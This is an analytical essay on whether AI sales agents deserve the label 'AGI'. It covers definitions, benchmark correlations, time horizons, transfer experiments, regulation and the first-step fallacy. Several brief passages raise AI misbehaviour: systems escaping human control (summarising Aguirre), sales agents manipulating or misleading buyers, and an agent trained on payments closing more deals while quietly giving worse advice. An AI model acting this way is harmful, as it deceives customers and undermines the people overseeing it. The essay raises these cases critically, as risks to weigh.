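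SAI would also be a poor name for a sales agent. It drops the word "general" but still requires a system that could learn to outdo people at anything they do, which is far more than a deployed sales agent has been shown to do. People write most of the agent's improvements, so how fast it learns on its own is largely unknown. A base model such as GPT-6 Astra, which learned unfamiliar video games in fewer actions than people needed, is a better example of progress toward SAI. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, so two people could disagree about which tasks outside human ability count.

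Chollet's term "flexibility", from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, is closer to what the candidate definition measures. The plainest label is "autonomous narrow agent", from which a buyer can understand that the system acts by itself within one kind of work. But that label also fits an agent that follows a script and fails at the first unexpected question.

This table judges each name by Wang's criteria, as a description of a sales agent.

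| Name | Close to common usage? | Sharp boundary? | Main use | Simple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI for a bounded domain | No | Yes, after outsiders fix the tasks | Comparing agents in one line of work | No |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | A new term | Partly, since "useful" is undefined | Setting a goal for AI research | Fairly |
| Flexibility | Fairly | Only with an added test | Separating adaptable agents from scripted ones | Yes |
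| Autonomous narrow agent | Yes | Only with an added test | Telling buyers what the product is | Yes |

A company could combine the plain label with a test result by describing its product as an autonomous narrow agent that passed a flexibility test for software sales. This description would convey everything the candidate establishes without suggesting that the agent can do other work.

### Who writes the definition and who certifies the result

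Aguilera Briones asks whether definitions of AGI could serve as public standards that settle disputes between independent judges, and rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria: whether it leads to a test, requires breadth, is explicit about autonomy, specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and keeps results comparable over time. The definition in OpenAI's Charter gets "partial" on all five. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain definition and Chollet's definition based on learning each get "high" on three and "partial" on two.

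The candidate definition would probably get "high" for its test, its explicit rules on human help and its comparison with experienced salespeople. It would get only "partial" for breadth, because the framework gives that rating to definitions that require breadth only within a bounded set of tasks. It would also get "partial" for comparability, since the task list changes every year. Testers could improve comparability by also running each new agent on the old lists.

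A separate, unscored audit of who controls the definition records who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it. Certification matters because the same party can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI reportedly did under its contract with Microsoft before the companies added an outside panel. Here is the audit applied to three claims about sales agents or agents in general. Tannenbaum's claim is about performance and doesn't mention AGI.

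| Audit question | SellScale's "sales AGI" | Sequoia's "functionally AGI" | Javo's parity with human chat staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the standard? | SellScale | Two Sequoia partners | Tannenbaum |
| Who gains? | SellScale and its investors | Sequoia, which invests in agent companies | Tannenbaum's company, which sells Javo |
| Who certifies? | SellScale | The same two partners | Tannenbaum |
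| Is there an outside check? | None known | None known | No claim of an independent statistical review |
| Who may revise it? | SellScale | The same two partners | Tannenbaum |

The audit gives nearly the same answers for all three claims, but they aren't equally credible. Tannenbaum reports a large trial with random assignment, which another company could try to repeat, whereas SellScale offered an advertisement. Aguilera Briones warns against treating someone's interest in a claim as proof that it is false. The audit is more useful for deciding what to ask for next, such as the raw data or a test by someone the vendor doesn't pay.

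Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and admits that the case for the framework is therefore plausible but not validated. Nobody has tested whether independent raters would give the same scores. The paper also discloses that its author would benefit professionally if governments adopted its approach.

### Risk and regulation

The name would matter more if it affected how governments treat an agent. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes regulating systems according to their autonomy, generality and intelligence. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, he considers a system strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means a wide scope, success at tasks the system wasn't specifically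 trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

Aguirre thinks the danger is greatest when a system has all three properties, because it could replace people and escape their control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) uses this idea to sort systems into risk tiers by how many of the properties they have. AlphaFold is in tier 1 because it excels at predicting protein structures but is neither autonomous nor general. OpenAI's model o3 is in tier 2 because it is general and intelligent. AGI, which has all three properties, is in tier 3.

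| Strong properties | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | A safety audit by national authorities |
| Two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| Three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |

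A typical sales agent would be in tier 1. It is autonomous in simple sales, but its scope is narrow, and Javo matched ordinary chat staff, not experts. An agent that passed the candidate definition's test would be in tier 2, with both autonomy and intelligence, because the pass marks come from experienced salespeople. It could also handle unfamiliar cases and learn new products, which are two features of strong generality, and would lack only the wide scope. The candidate definition would therefore be useful, whatever it is called, for identifying the sales agents closest to tier 3.

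The base model could be in a higher tier than the agent built on it. The strongest base models are general, match experts at many tasks, and become autonomous when someone adds a harness. Under Aguirre's wording, they may therefore have all three properties. A regulator who looked only at the finished product might see a modest sales tool and overlook what the model inside it could do elsewhere.

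Counting a system's properties is a rough guide to its danger. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre lists a bot that bids in auctions among the least problematic systems, but he warns that tools can be dangerous, as chainsaws are. He names personalised persuasion and manipulation as a significant threat even from AI short of AGI. Sales agents are built to persuade, and one flawed agent can mislead thousands of buyers in a day, so a low tier shouldn't exempt them from rules on honest selling.

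Aguirre's proposal on liability, which is not law, would give companies a reason to avoid the AGI label. Developers of highly general, capable and autonomous AI would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had taken care. Ordinary liability rules would apply to narrow AI, but only if its developers had designed and trained it for a fixed, quite limited set of tasks. A sales agent that runs on a general-purpose model may not qualify as narrow, and a company that had advertised the agent as AGI would find it harder to argue that it did.

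Existing law also distinguishes the model from the product. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as a product that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The strongest base models clearly meet the first definition. A sales agent built on one of them may not meet the second if its harness confines it to selling.

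California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in 2025, similarly applies to models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its rules for "frontier" models depend on the amount of computing used in training. Neither law has a category for generality within one domain, so calling an agent "AGI for sales" wouldn't change a company's duties under them. The name could matter more under ordinary rules against misleading advertising, because a customer who pays for AGI may reasonably expect it to handle more than sales.

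## Testing whether skill in one domain predicts skill in others

Success at selling would be evidence of general intelligence if it predicted what an agent could do outside sales. Models that sell well might also tend to do other work well, which is a correlation across models. Or getting better at selling might cause a model to get better at other work, which is transfer. One can exist without the other. Pupils with good marks in physics usually have good marks in history too, but a school wouldn't expect to raise its history marks by replacing history lessons with extra physics. A correlation would be enough for a company to guess at an agent's other abilities from its sales, but getting better at selling would cause progress toward AGI only if the skill transferred.

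### The general factor in people

Psychologists have studied this correlation in people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the pattern. To measure a general factor, researchers give many people the same tests and find the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people, called the first principal component.

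The size of the factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.45, a single factor accounts for about 50% of the variation in scores, compared with 10% if the tests are unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual range for people as 40% to 60%. This factor also predicts how well people do at school and in many kinds of job, so an employer can learn something from a short test about how an applicant will do at work they have never tried. Treating an AI agent's sales record as a sign of AGI requires a similar inference, from skill at sales to skill at other work.

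Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test used many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them. In that case, *g* would summarise people's scores without causing them.

### The general factor in models

Krakauer applied the same method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The data covered 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but published scores were available for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. Nineteen models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation among these models.

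Much of that 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together, just as height and vocabulary rise together in a group of children of different ages. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation between benchmarks was then 0.71, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variation. The formula above gives the same share for five tests with that correlation. A model that is unusually good at one of these benchmarks for its date is therefore usually good at the others too.

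Other researchers have found much the same. Krakauer cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that a few dimensions explained most of the differences between about a hundred public models. The researchers could also predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents from simpler tests without tools or long tasks. This is the best historical support for expecting a good sales agent to be good at other work, though the models studied are now old.

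*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) identified one main dimension of general capability and a smaller second dimension. Models high on the second dimension, such as Anthropic's Claude models, did better at agent tasks but worse at mathematics and vision than their general level suggested. Selling is an agent task, so a strong sales record might partly reflect this second dimension and overstate a model's ability elsewhere.

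The general factor may also be weakening. In Krakauer's data, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies' growing specialisation. But each figure comes from only seven models, too few to establish a decline. The four models released after September 2024 appeared to differ along a second dimension, separating those that reason at length from those that recall a lot, but the sample was too small for Krakauer to confirm this statistically.

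Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. After subtracting the factor from scores on the five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. But the subtraction alone would produce almost exactly this result. The five benchmarks have about equal weight in the factor, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and a high one must be offset by low ones. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, although particular pairs of benchmarks could still show one.

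### Why the factor may mean less for models

A general factor in models' scores does not necessarily indicate a general ability, even if a general factor in people's scores does. Psychologists can test thousands of people who grew up in different families and schools. The models in Krakauer's data came from seven organisations, which trained them on overlapping collections of internet text and knew many of the benchmarks in advance. If a company hires experts to write training examples in law, medicine and programming, its model may improve at all three without any underlying ability common to them. Ilić and Gignac conclude that "achievement" is a better word than "intelligence" for what the scores measure.

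The factor also depends on which tests researchers include. None of Krakauer's five main benchmarks requires a model to persuade anyone or detect that a customer is annoyed. Even between two similar benchmarks, a programming test and a difficult test of general knowledge, Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04, though few models had taken both.

A further problem arises when all the models under comparison are good. Suppose a study covers every model of the past five years and finds a correlation of 0.80 between general ability and skill at selling. A company choosing an agent today would consider only the strongest models, whose general ability might vary a third as much. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, the correlation among those models is:

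*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the original correlation, and *u* is the spread of general ability among the strongest models divided by the original spread. With *r* = 0.80 and *u* = 1/3, the result is about 0.41.

The correlation falls because the strongest models differ less in general ability, while everything else that affects their sales varies as much as before. For example, if general ability contributes a standard deviation of 8 points to sales scores across all the models and everything else contributes 6, the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (since 8² + 6² = 10²). Among the strongest models, general ability contributes only 2.7 points while everything else still contributes 6, so general ability explains about 16% of the variation in sales scores, down from 64%.

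Sales figures would show an even weaker relationship, because they also depend on the product and the customers. If skill at selling accounts for only half of the variation in sales, the measured correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.29. A study would need more than 90 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Many of those agents would share a base model, so they wouldn't count as separate cases. A company that compares five leading agents and sees no relationship between sales and other abilities has learned almost nothing about whether one exists.

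### Jagged profiles

Models can show a strong general factor and still be jagged, meaning far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on programming and 5, 10 and 15 on running a kitchen, while an ordinary person scores 60 on both. The two skills are perfectly correlated across the models, but the best model scores 30 points above the person on programming and 45 points below on running a kitchen. The general factor describes how models differ from one another, while claims about AGI usually compare a model with people.

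Scores on the three versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark show how uneven models can be even on related tests. In the first two versions, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other. The third uses video games without instructions. These are some of the results ARC Prize lists for models tested between July and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
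|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small tie on the first version and are about two points apart on the second. On the third, Sonnet's score is 28 times as high, a gap that the puzzle scores alone gave no reason to expect.

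Puzzle scores still partly predict game scores. Across the 19 entries from those months with scores on both versions, the correlation between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 is about 0.73. No model that scored below 96% on ARC-AGI-1 got more than about 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Among these models, a high score on the puzzles seems to be necessary for doing well at the games, but it is not enough.

The scoring may also exaggerate the differences. ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra actions, so a model that finished every level but took four times as many actions as the human baseline would score only about 6%. Scores also depend on the harness, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, so some low scorers may be closer to the leaders than they appear.

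### Time horizons in different domains

METR's time horizons allow a comparison across more varied work. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

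The 27-hour figure is for a 50% success rate, so a company that wants a dependable agent has to look at much shorter tasks. METR models success as a curve. For a typical model in its early data, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. If the newer tasks follow the same curve, the 80% horizon is a little over five hours. That is still remarkable, but it falls short of the full day of "reliable" work that Sequoia expected by 2028.

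The horizon is also specific to the kind of work tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

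METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides some evidence for this, using nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter when operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. METR (2026), a note on the limits of the measure, repeats that comparison. The absolute figures are now old, but a sales agent with a similar gap might write an excellent message to a supplier and then fail to fill in the form on the supplier's website.

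Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the gap. They caused 75% of the failures that one computer-use benchmark's designers examined. A model can therefore fail a whole category of work because it lacks one basic skill, and may improve quickly once developers fix that weakness. METR found that horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software but were roughly two years behind.

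Driving improved much more slowly. Tesla's self-driving software gained about 0.6 doublings a year, which means the distance or time it could manage doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, its performance grows 2.3-fold in two years, while a software horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Rapid progress in one field of AI therefore need not bring equally rapid progress in another. Because Tesla's system and the language models are different AIs, the comparison doesn't show that a single model's abilities improve at different rates.

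Task length isn't always a good measure of difficulty, even within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An AI therefore needs a much smaller improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

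Price is an even worse measure of difficulty. METR found that OpenAI's model o1 did no better on cheap freelance programming jobs than on expensive ones. If selling is similar, the value of the deals an agent closes would be a poor guide to how hard they were. For example, a $40,000 renewal from a satisfied customer may be easier to close than a $200 sale to a sceptical one.

### Work that is hard to check

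Models tend to be strongest where a computer can check the answer. In programming, for example, developers can let a model attempt thousands of problems and reward the attempts that pass the tests. This method, called reinforcement learning, is harder to use for work whose quality takes months to judge. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check work might not have sped up as much.

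METR's November report included some of this harder work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks.

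Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a similar gap between benchmarks and everyday research. Naam used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, to estimate each model's time horizon on METR's measure, meaning the length of task it should complete 80% of the time. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. An estimate of ten hours would therefore correspond to about 18 minutes at OpenAI and 15 at Google. This suggests that a single general score can badly overstate what models can do in a real workplace, even if it ranks them correctly.

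Part of that gap may come from stricter judging. A program that checks an answer usually tests only a few things, whereas a colleague may reject correct work because it is unusable for another reason. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most real jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of the organisation.

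Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. On a benchmark of legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Models' judgements of philosophical arguments have also moved steadily closer to those of experts, and Todd expects the two to match by the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. Kinniment and colleagues likewise find that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score. The evidence that the gap is large now is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is permanent.

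Selling falls between the two kinds of work. A company can check within minutes whether a customer has paid, so it could train an agent on that result. But it may not learn whether the customer bought the right plan until the contract comes up for renewal a year later. An agent trained on payments alone could become better at closing sales and worse at giving advice, and the sales figures would not show the decline in advice for months.

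### Whether training in one domain helps in others

None of these comparisons establishes whether learning one skill improves another. To find out, researchers have to train a model in one domain and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They first tested more than 20 public models tuned for reasoning, and found that most of the models that did well at mathematics had not transferred their gains to other domains. But the models differed in many ways, so the researchers could not isolate the reason from this comparison.

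The researchers then trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Versions trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other domains, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Two models with the same mathematics score could therefore differ greatly in their other abilities, depending on how they had learned mathematics.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) compares reinforcement learning in six domains. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained in other domains, but needed training in the same domain to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. The researchers link this difference to pre-training, which includes a lot of mathematics, code and science but much less of the other three.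 Training in one domain may therefore help a model use what it already knows about other domains, but not add to that knowledge.

This is evidence for transfer, but only indirect evidence about selling. Both experiments used small, old models by current standards, and neither trained a model to sell. If their results apply, training an agent to sell might improve its customer service or business writing, which are common in pre-training data. It would probably help it less with a company's unusual purchasing rules, which aren't on the internet.

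Success on one part of a task can also fail to carry over to the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of the two models playing the benchmark's games. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, and it never recovered from its mistake. Newer models do far better at these games, but any test that records only success can miss this kind of misunderstanding. A sales agent might close deals because it offers a discount early, and whoever configured it might conclude that it understands customers.

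### Majumdar's bound on transfer

Majumdar offers a mathematical limit on what practice can show about an agent's wider ability. Suppose an agent practises on *n* tasks drawn independently from one task distribution, and its scores lie between 0 and 1. The theorem limits the expected difference between its average score on the practice tasks and its true average over the whole distribution:

|expected difference| ≤ √(2*I* / *n*)

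*I* is the mutual information between the practice tasks and the agent trained on them, which roughly measures how much the agent has learned about those particular tasks. It is high for an agent that memorises every practice conversation and low for one that learns only a few broad rules. If *I* is 50 (in natural units) and the agent practises on 10,000 tasks, the limit is √(100/10,000), or 0.10. With 1,000 tasks, the limit is about 0.32, so an agent that averaged 0.92 in practice could do much worse with new customers.

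Majumdar presents this as a theorem about bounded transfer, but it applies only when the practice tasks and the new ones come from the same distribution. It can help a company predict how its agent will treat next month's buyers if they resemble this month's, but it gives no guarantee about procurement or recruiting. If 70% of procurement work consists of tasks that never arise in sales, an agent's average score could fall by as much as 0.70 when it moves from sales to procurement.

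The theorem doesn't support Majumdar's further claim that when *I* is small, gains in practice can't reliably certify large gains across the distribution. A smaller *I* makes the limit smaller, so practice scores become a better guide to the true average. An agent with little capacity to learn may not gain much from practice, but that is a separate question from whether its practice scores are reliable.

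### What a sales result combines

An agent's sales depend both on the abilities of its base model and on the work people put into the harness and the company's data. If an agent starts to close 20% more deals, the base model's developer may have released a better version, an engineer may have rewritten the prompt, or the marketing team may have added a clear comparison of the plans to the website. Only the new model would be likely to make the agent better at unrelated work.

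A harness can raise a model's score without making the model more general. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a harness built by the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The harness had the model refine its answers repeatedly, which raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5, so the harness worked with more than one model, but Chollet and colleagues note that the harnesses of this kind they had seen were specific to one domain. A good sales harness might similarly make any base model better at selling without making it better at anything else.

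A company can separate the three influences by changing one at a time and repeating the same sales tasks. It can run another base model in the same harness, replace the harness with a plain one that contains only a goal and basic tools, or give the agent the documents of another company in the same trade. Engineers often adjust a harness to suit one model, so a drop in performance after swapping the model might partly reflect a poor match. Testing two models in each of two harnesses would reveal this.

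### A relocation test

Moving the agent to another job tests its generality more directly. Procurement is a good first choice because it also involves finding companies, asking about their products and negotiating, but from the buyer's side. Recruiting also resembles a sales funnel, since many candidates enter it and few receive an offer. Testers would remove any rule that limits the agent to sales, then measure how much its performance falls and how much rebuilding it needs.

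The test needs at least two versions of the agent, the complete sales agent and its base model in a plain harness. Each first attempts procurement with nothing but a goal and access to the necessary software. Each then tries again with the manual that a new human employee would receive. Here are some invented results, on a scale where experienced employees average 0.90 in both jobs:

| Version | Sales | Procurement without the manual | Procurement with the manual |
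|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales agent | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Base model in a plain harness | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The sales agent loses 0.17 when it moves to procurement, even with the manual, and keeps about 82% of its original score. This is weaker evidence of generality than it appears, because the plain version does almost as well in procurement, so nearly all of what the agent keeps comes from the base model. The sales harness adds 0.22 in sales but only 0.01 in procurement. Without the manual, the harness makes the agent worse at procurement, perhaps because its prompt still encourages the agent to promote a product when it should be questioning a supplier.

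Testers should also count the hours engineers need to bring each version up to 0.90 in procurement. If the sales agent takes 240 hours and the plain version takes 300, the work done for sales has saved only 20% of the effort. If the sales agent takes only 30 hours, much more of what it has is useful in both jobs. The count should include new documents, tools and rules as well as changes to the prompt, or a company could hide the rebuilding by calling it data preparation.

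Detecting small differences between two versions requires many tasks. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a difference of 0.05 with reasonable confidence takes about 400 tasks per version, and detecting the 0.01 difference in the table would take about 10,000. Testers would also need to give both versions the same tasks and keep the graders from knowing which version did the work.

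The relocation test can also measure transfer if the agent learned something from selling. The agent that Zhang and colleagues tested on Alibaba's wholesale site revised its own playbook of strategies as it worked. Researchers could give one copy the revised playbook and another the original, then assign both to procurement. Because the copies would share a base model and harness, any difference in their performance would come from what the first had learned by selling.

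Success at one similar job would still be weak evidence of generality. An agent that can sell software and buy office chairs may only have learned to handle commercial email. Later tests should use jobs less like sales, such as scheduling a hospital's staff or working out why a lift keeps stopping between floors. Outsiders should choose these jobs after the developers have stopped changing the agent, as with the unfamiliar cases in the candidate definition.

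## Judging whether bounded agents are steps toward general intelligence

A sales agent could fail every test of generality today and still be a step toward AGI. Calling it "early AGI" implies that it is such a step, because an early form of something leads to the later form. Sceptics have objected to this kind of reasoning since the 1960s.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that optimism about AI rested on a "first step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), explains that anyone who calls an early success a first step already assumes that a successful last step will follow. Someone who climbs a hill gets closer to the sky, but can't conclude that they will reach it by climbing further.

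In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies the argument to later systems. People hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward something much more general. Mitchell considers it a fallacy to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who compared this assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a moon landing. In her view, the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, which people use without noticing.

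The modest form of the argument is that a success is weak evidence of progress toward AGI if it would probably have happened anyway. Suppose someone thinks a line of research has a 50% chance of leading to AGI, and that good sales agents have a 90% chance of appearing if it does and an 80% chance if it doesn't. When good sales agents appear, that person's estimate should rise only to about 53%. Dreyfus also makes a much stronger claim, that there is no reason to think AI is making progress toward its goal, or even that the goal is possible.

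Mitchell also describes a mistake people tend to make, which is to assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for a machine. DeepMind's researchers called the board game Go one of the most challenging domains, but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades was much harder for AI. A sales agent may draw on hundreds of pages of product documentation that would take a recruit weeks to learn, and still sell tickets to a conference that has already ended.

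People also name programs after human abilities they hope the programs have. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that a researcher who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood anything. SellScale's "sales AGI" would likewise have to seem generally intelligent under a neutral name.

### Chess, Go and language models

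Deep Blue fits the sceptics' argument well. Its method of searching through chess positions did not lead to today's general models.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is a less clear case. It could play only Go, but a year later its successor AlphaZero used a more general version of the same method to master chess and the Japanese game shogi as well. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo relied on. Some of the methods behind AlphaGo contributed to more general systems, although AlphaGo itself was not an early general intelligence.

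Language models received general training first, and companies then turned them into narrow products such as sales agents. GPT-3 has therefore become a poor example for Mitchell's argument, since its successors can do far more kinds of work. She wrote in 2021 that deep-learning systems often couldn't transfer what they had learned to new situations, but the best models have now mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Dreyfus's stronger claim is now very hard to defend, although the agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove suggests common sense is still a weakness.

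The same history also weakens the claim about sales agents. If the general model came first, the sales agent built on it is an application of that model, not an earlier stage in its development. The sceptics' argument also still holds in its modest form, which is that good sales figures don't show that selling leads to anything more general. Anyone who calls a sales agent a step has to explain how it contributes to later systems, which it could do in at least three ways.

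### Showing what the base model can do

A sales agent may show what its base model can do unsupervised. Its customers ask questions that no test designer chose, and it talks to so many of them that rare mistakes appear. If a mistake occurs once in 10,000 conversations, an agent that holds 5,000 conversations a day would make it about every two days, but a test of 300 conversations would miss it 97% of the time. Companies also learn how much freedom they can safely give an agent, which they couldn't learn from a test.

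But a sales agent can show an ability without adding to it. At most, its success is a sign of progress made elsewhere, and not a very clear one, because sales also reflect the work staff put into the harness.

To isolate the model's contribution, a company could swap base models while keeping the harness fixed. It would record the share of unfamiliar requests each model handled without help, then compare that share with the model's results in unrelated work. If both rose together, sales performance would be a useful indicator of general progress. But if the share rose only when staff edited the prompt, it would mostly measure the staff's work.

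### Paying for better models and supplying data

Revenue from sales agents can pay for research, though the sums may be small. A conversation with Javo costs about $0.06. If all of that went to the developer of the base model, a billion conversations would bring in $60 million, less than a thousandth of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. Agents that sell to large companies may bring in more. But if funding research were enough to make a sales agent a step toward AGI, any profitable product would be one too, including a tool that translates menus.

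Records of sales conversations are a more specific contribution. They show what happened in each conversation and whether the customer paid, so a developer could use them for reinforcement learning. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that pooling the experience of many copies of a system speeds up its development, and gives self-driving vehicles as an example.

Drexler also points out that an AI system can use a skill without learning anything, which is a problem for this argument. An agent can hold a million conversations without changing its base model. Zhang and colleagues' agent did learn from experience, but it stored the lessons in a sales playbook. The company that runs an agent may also refuse to share its records with the model's developer.

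Earlier experiments found that training in one domain sometimes helps in others, but they didn't include selling. A developer could test whether sales training helps with other work by training two copies of a base model, one on sales records and the other on the same amount of ordinary business text. The sales records would be contributing to more general ability if the copy trained on them did better at work unrelated to selling, but not if it improved only at selling or became worse at other work.

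### Forcing builders to solve general problems

To sell over several weeks, an agent has to remember what a buyer said, keep to a long plan and recover from its own mistakes. Agents outside sales face these problems too. *Defining AI Agents* treats learning, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intentions consistent) as features of agents in any field.

A solution to one of these problems can help in many kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's own context management. This is good evidence that better memory can let a model use abilities it already has, but not that sales agents produced the improvement. Companies that build coding agents face the same problems, and when Sequoia's partners announced that long-horizon agents had arrived, they credited coding agents.

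Many of the solutions sales companies find also apply only to selling. A rule that makes an agent check a product's cost before quoting a price won't help a hospital schedule its nurses. Mitchell recalls that the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules written by specialists, often failed in new situations because the specialists relied on common sense they hadn't written down. A harness full of sales rules can fail in the same way, even when the model inside it is much more capable than an expert system.

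The best evidence for this route would be a component that engineers built for a sales agent and that, without changes, improved an agent doing very different work. The sales company would then have solved a general problem. If engineers had to rewrite the component, or the next base model made it unnecessary, its contribution would be small. The sales company would also need to have built the component first, because copying a memory system from a coding agent doesn't advance anything.

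### Many services in place of one general agent

Sales agents could also contribute to AGI without becoming more general themselves. A company with separate agents for sales, law, accounting and every other kind of work might be able to do anything a general agent could.

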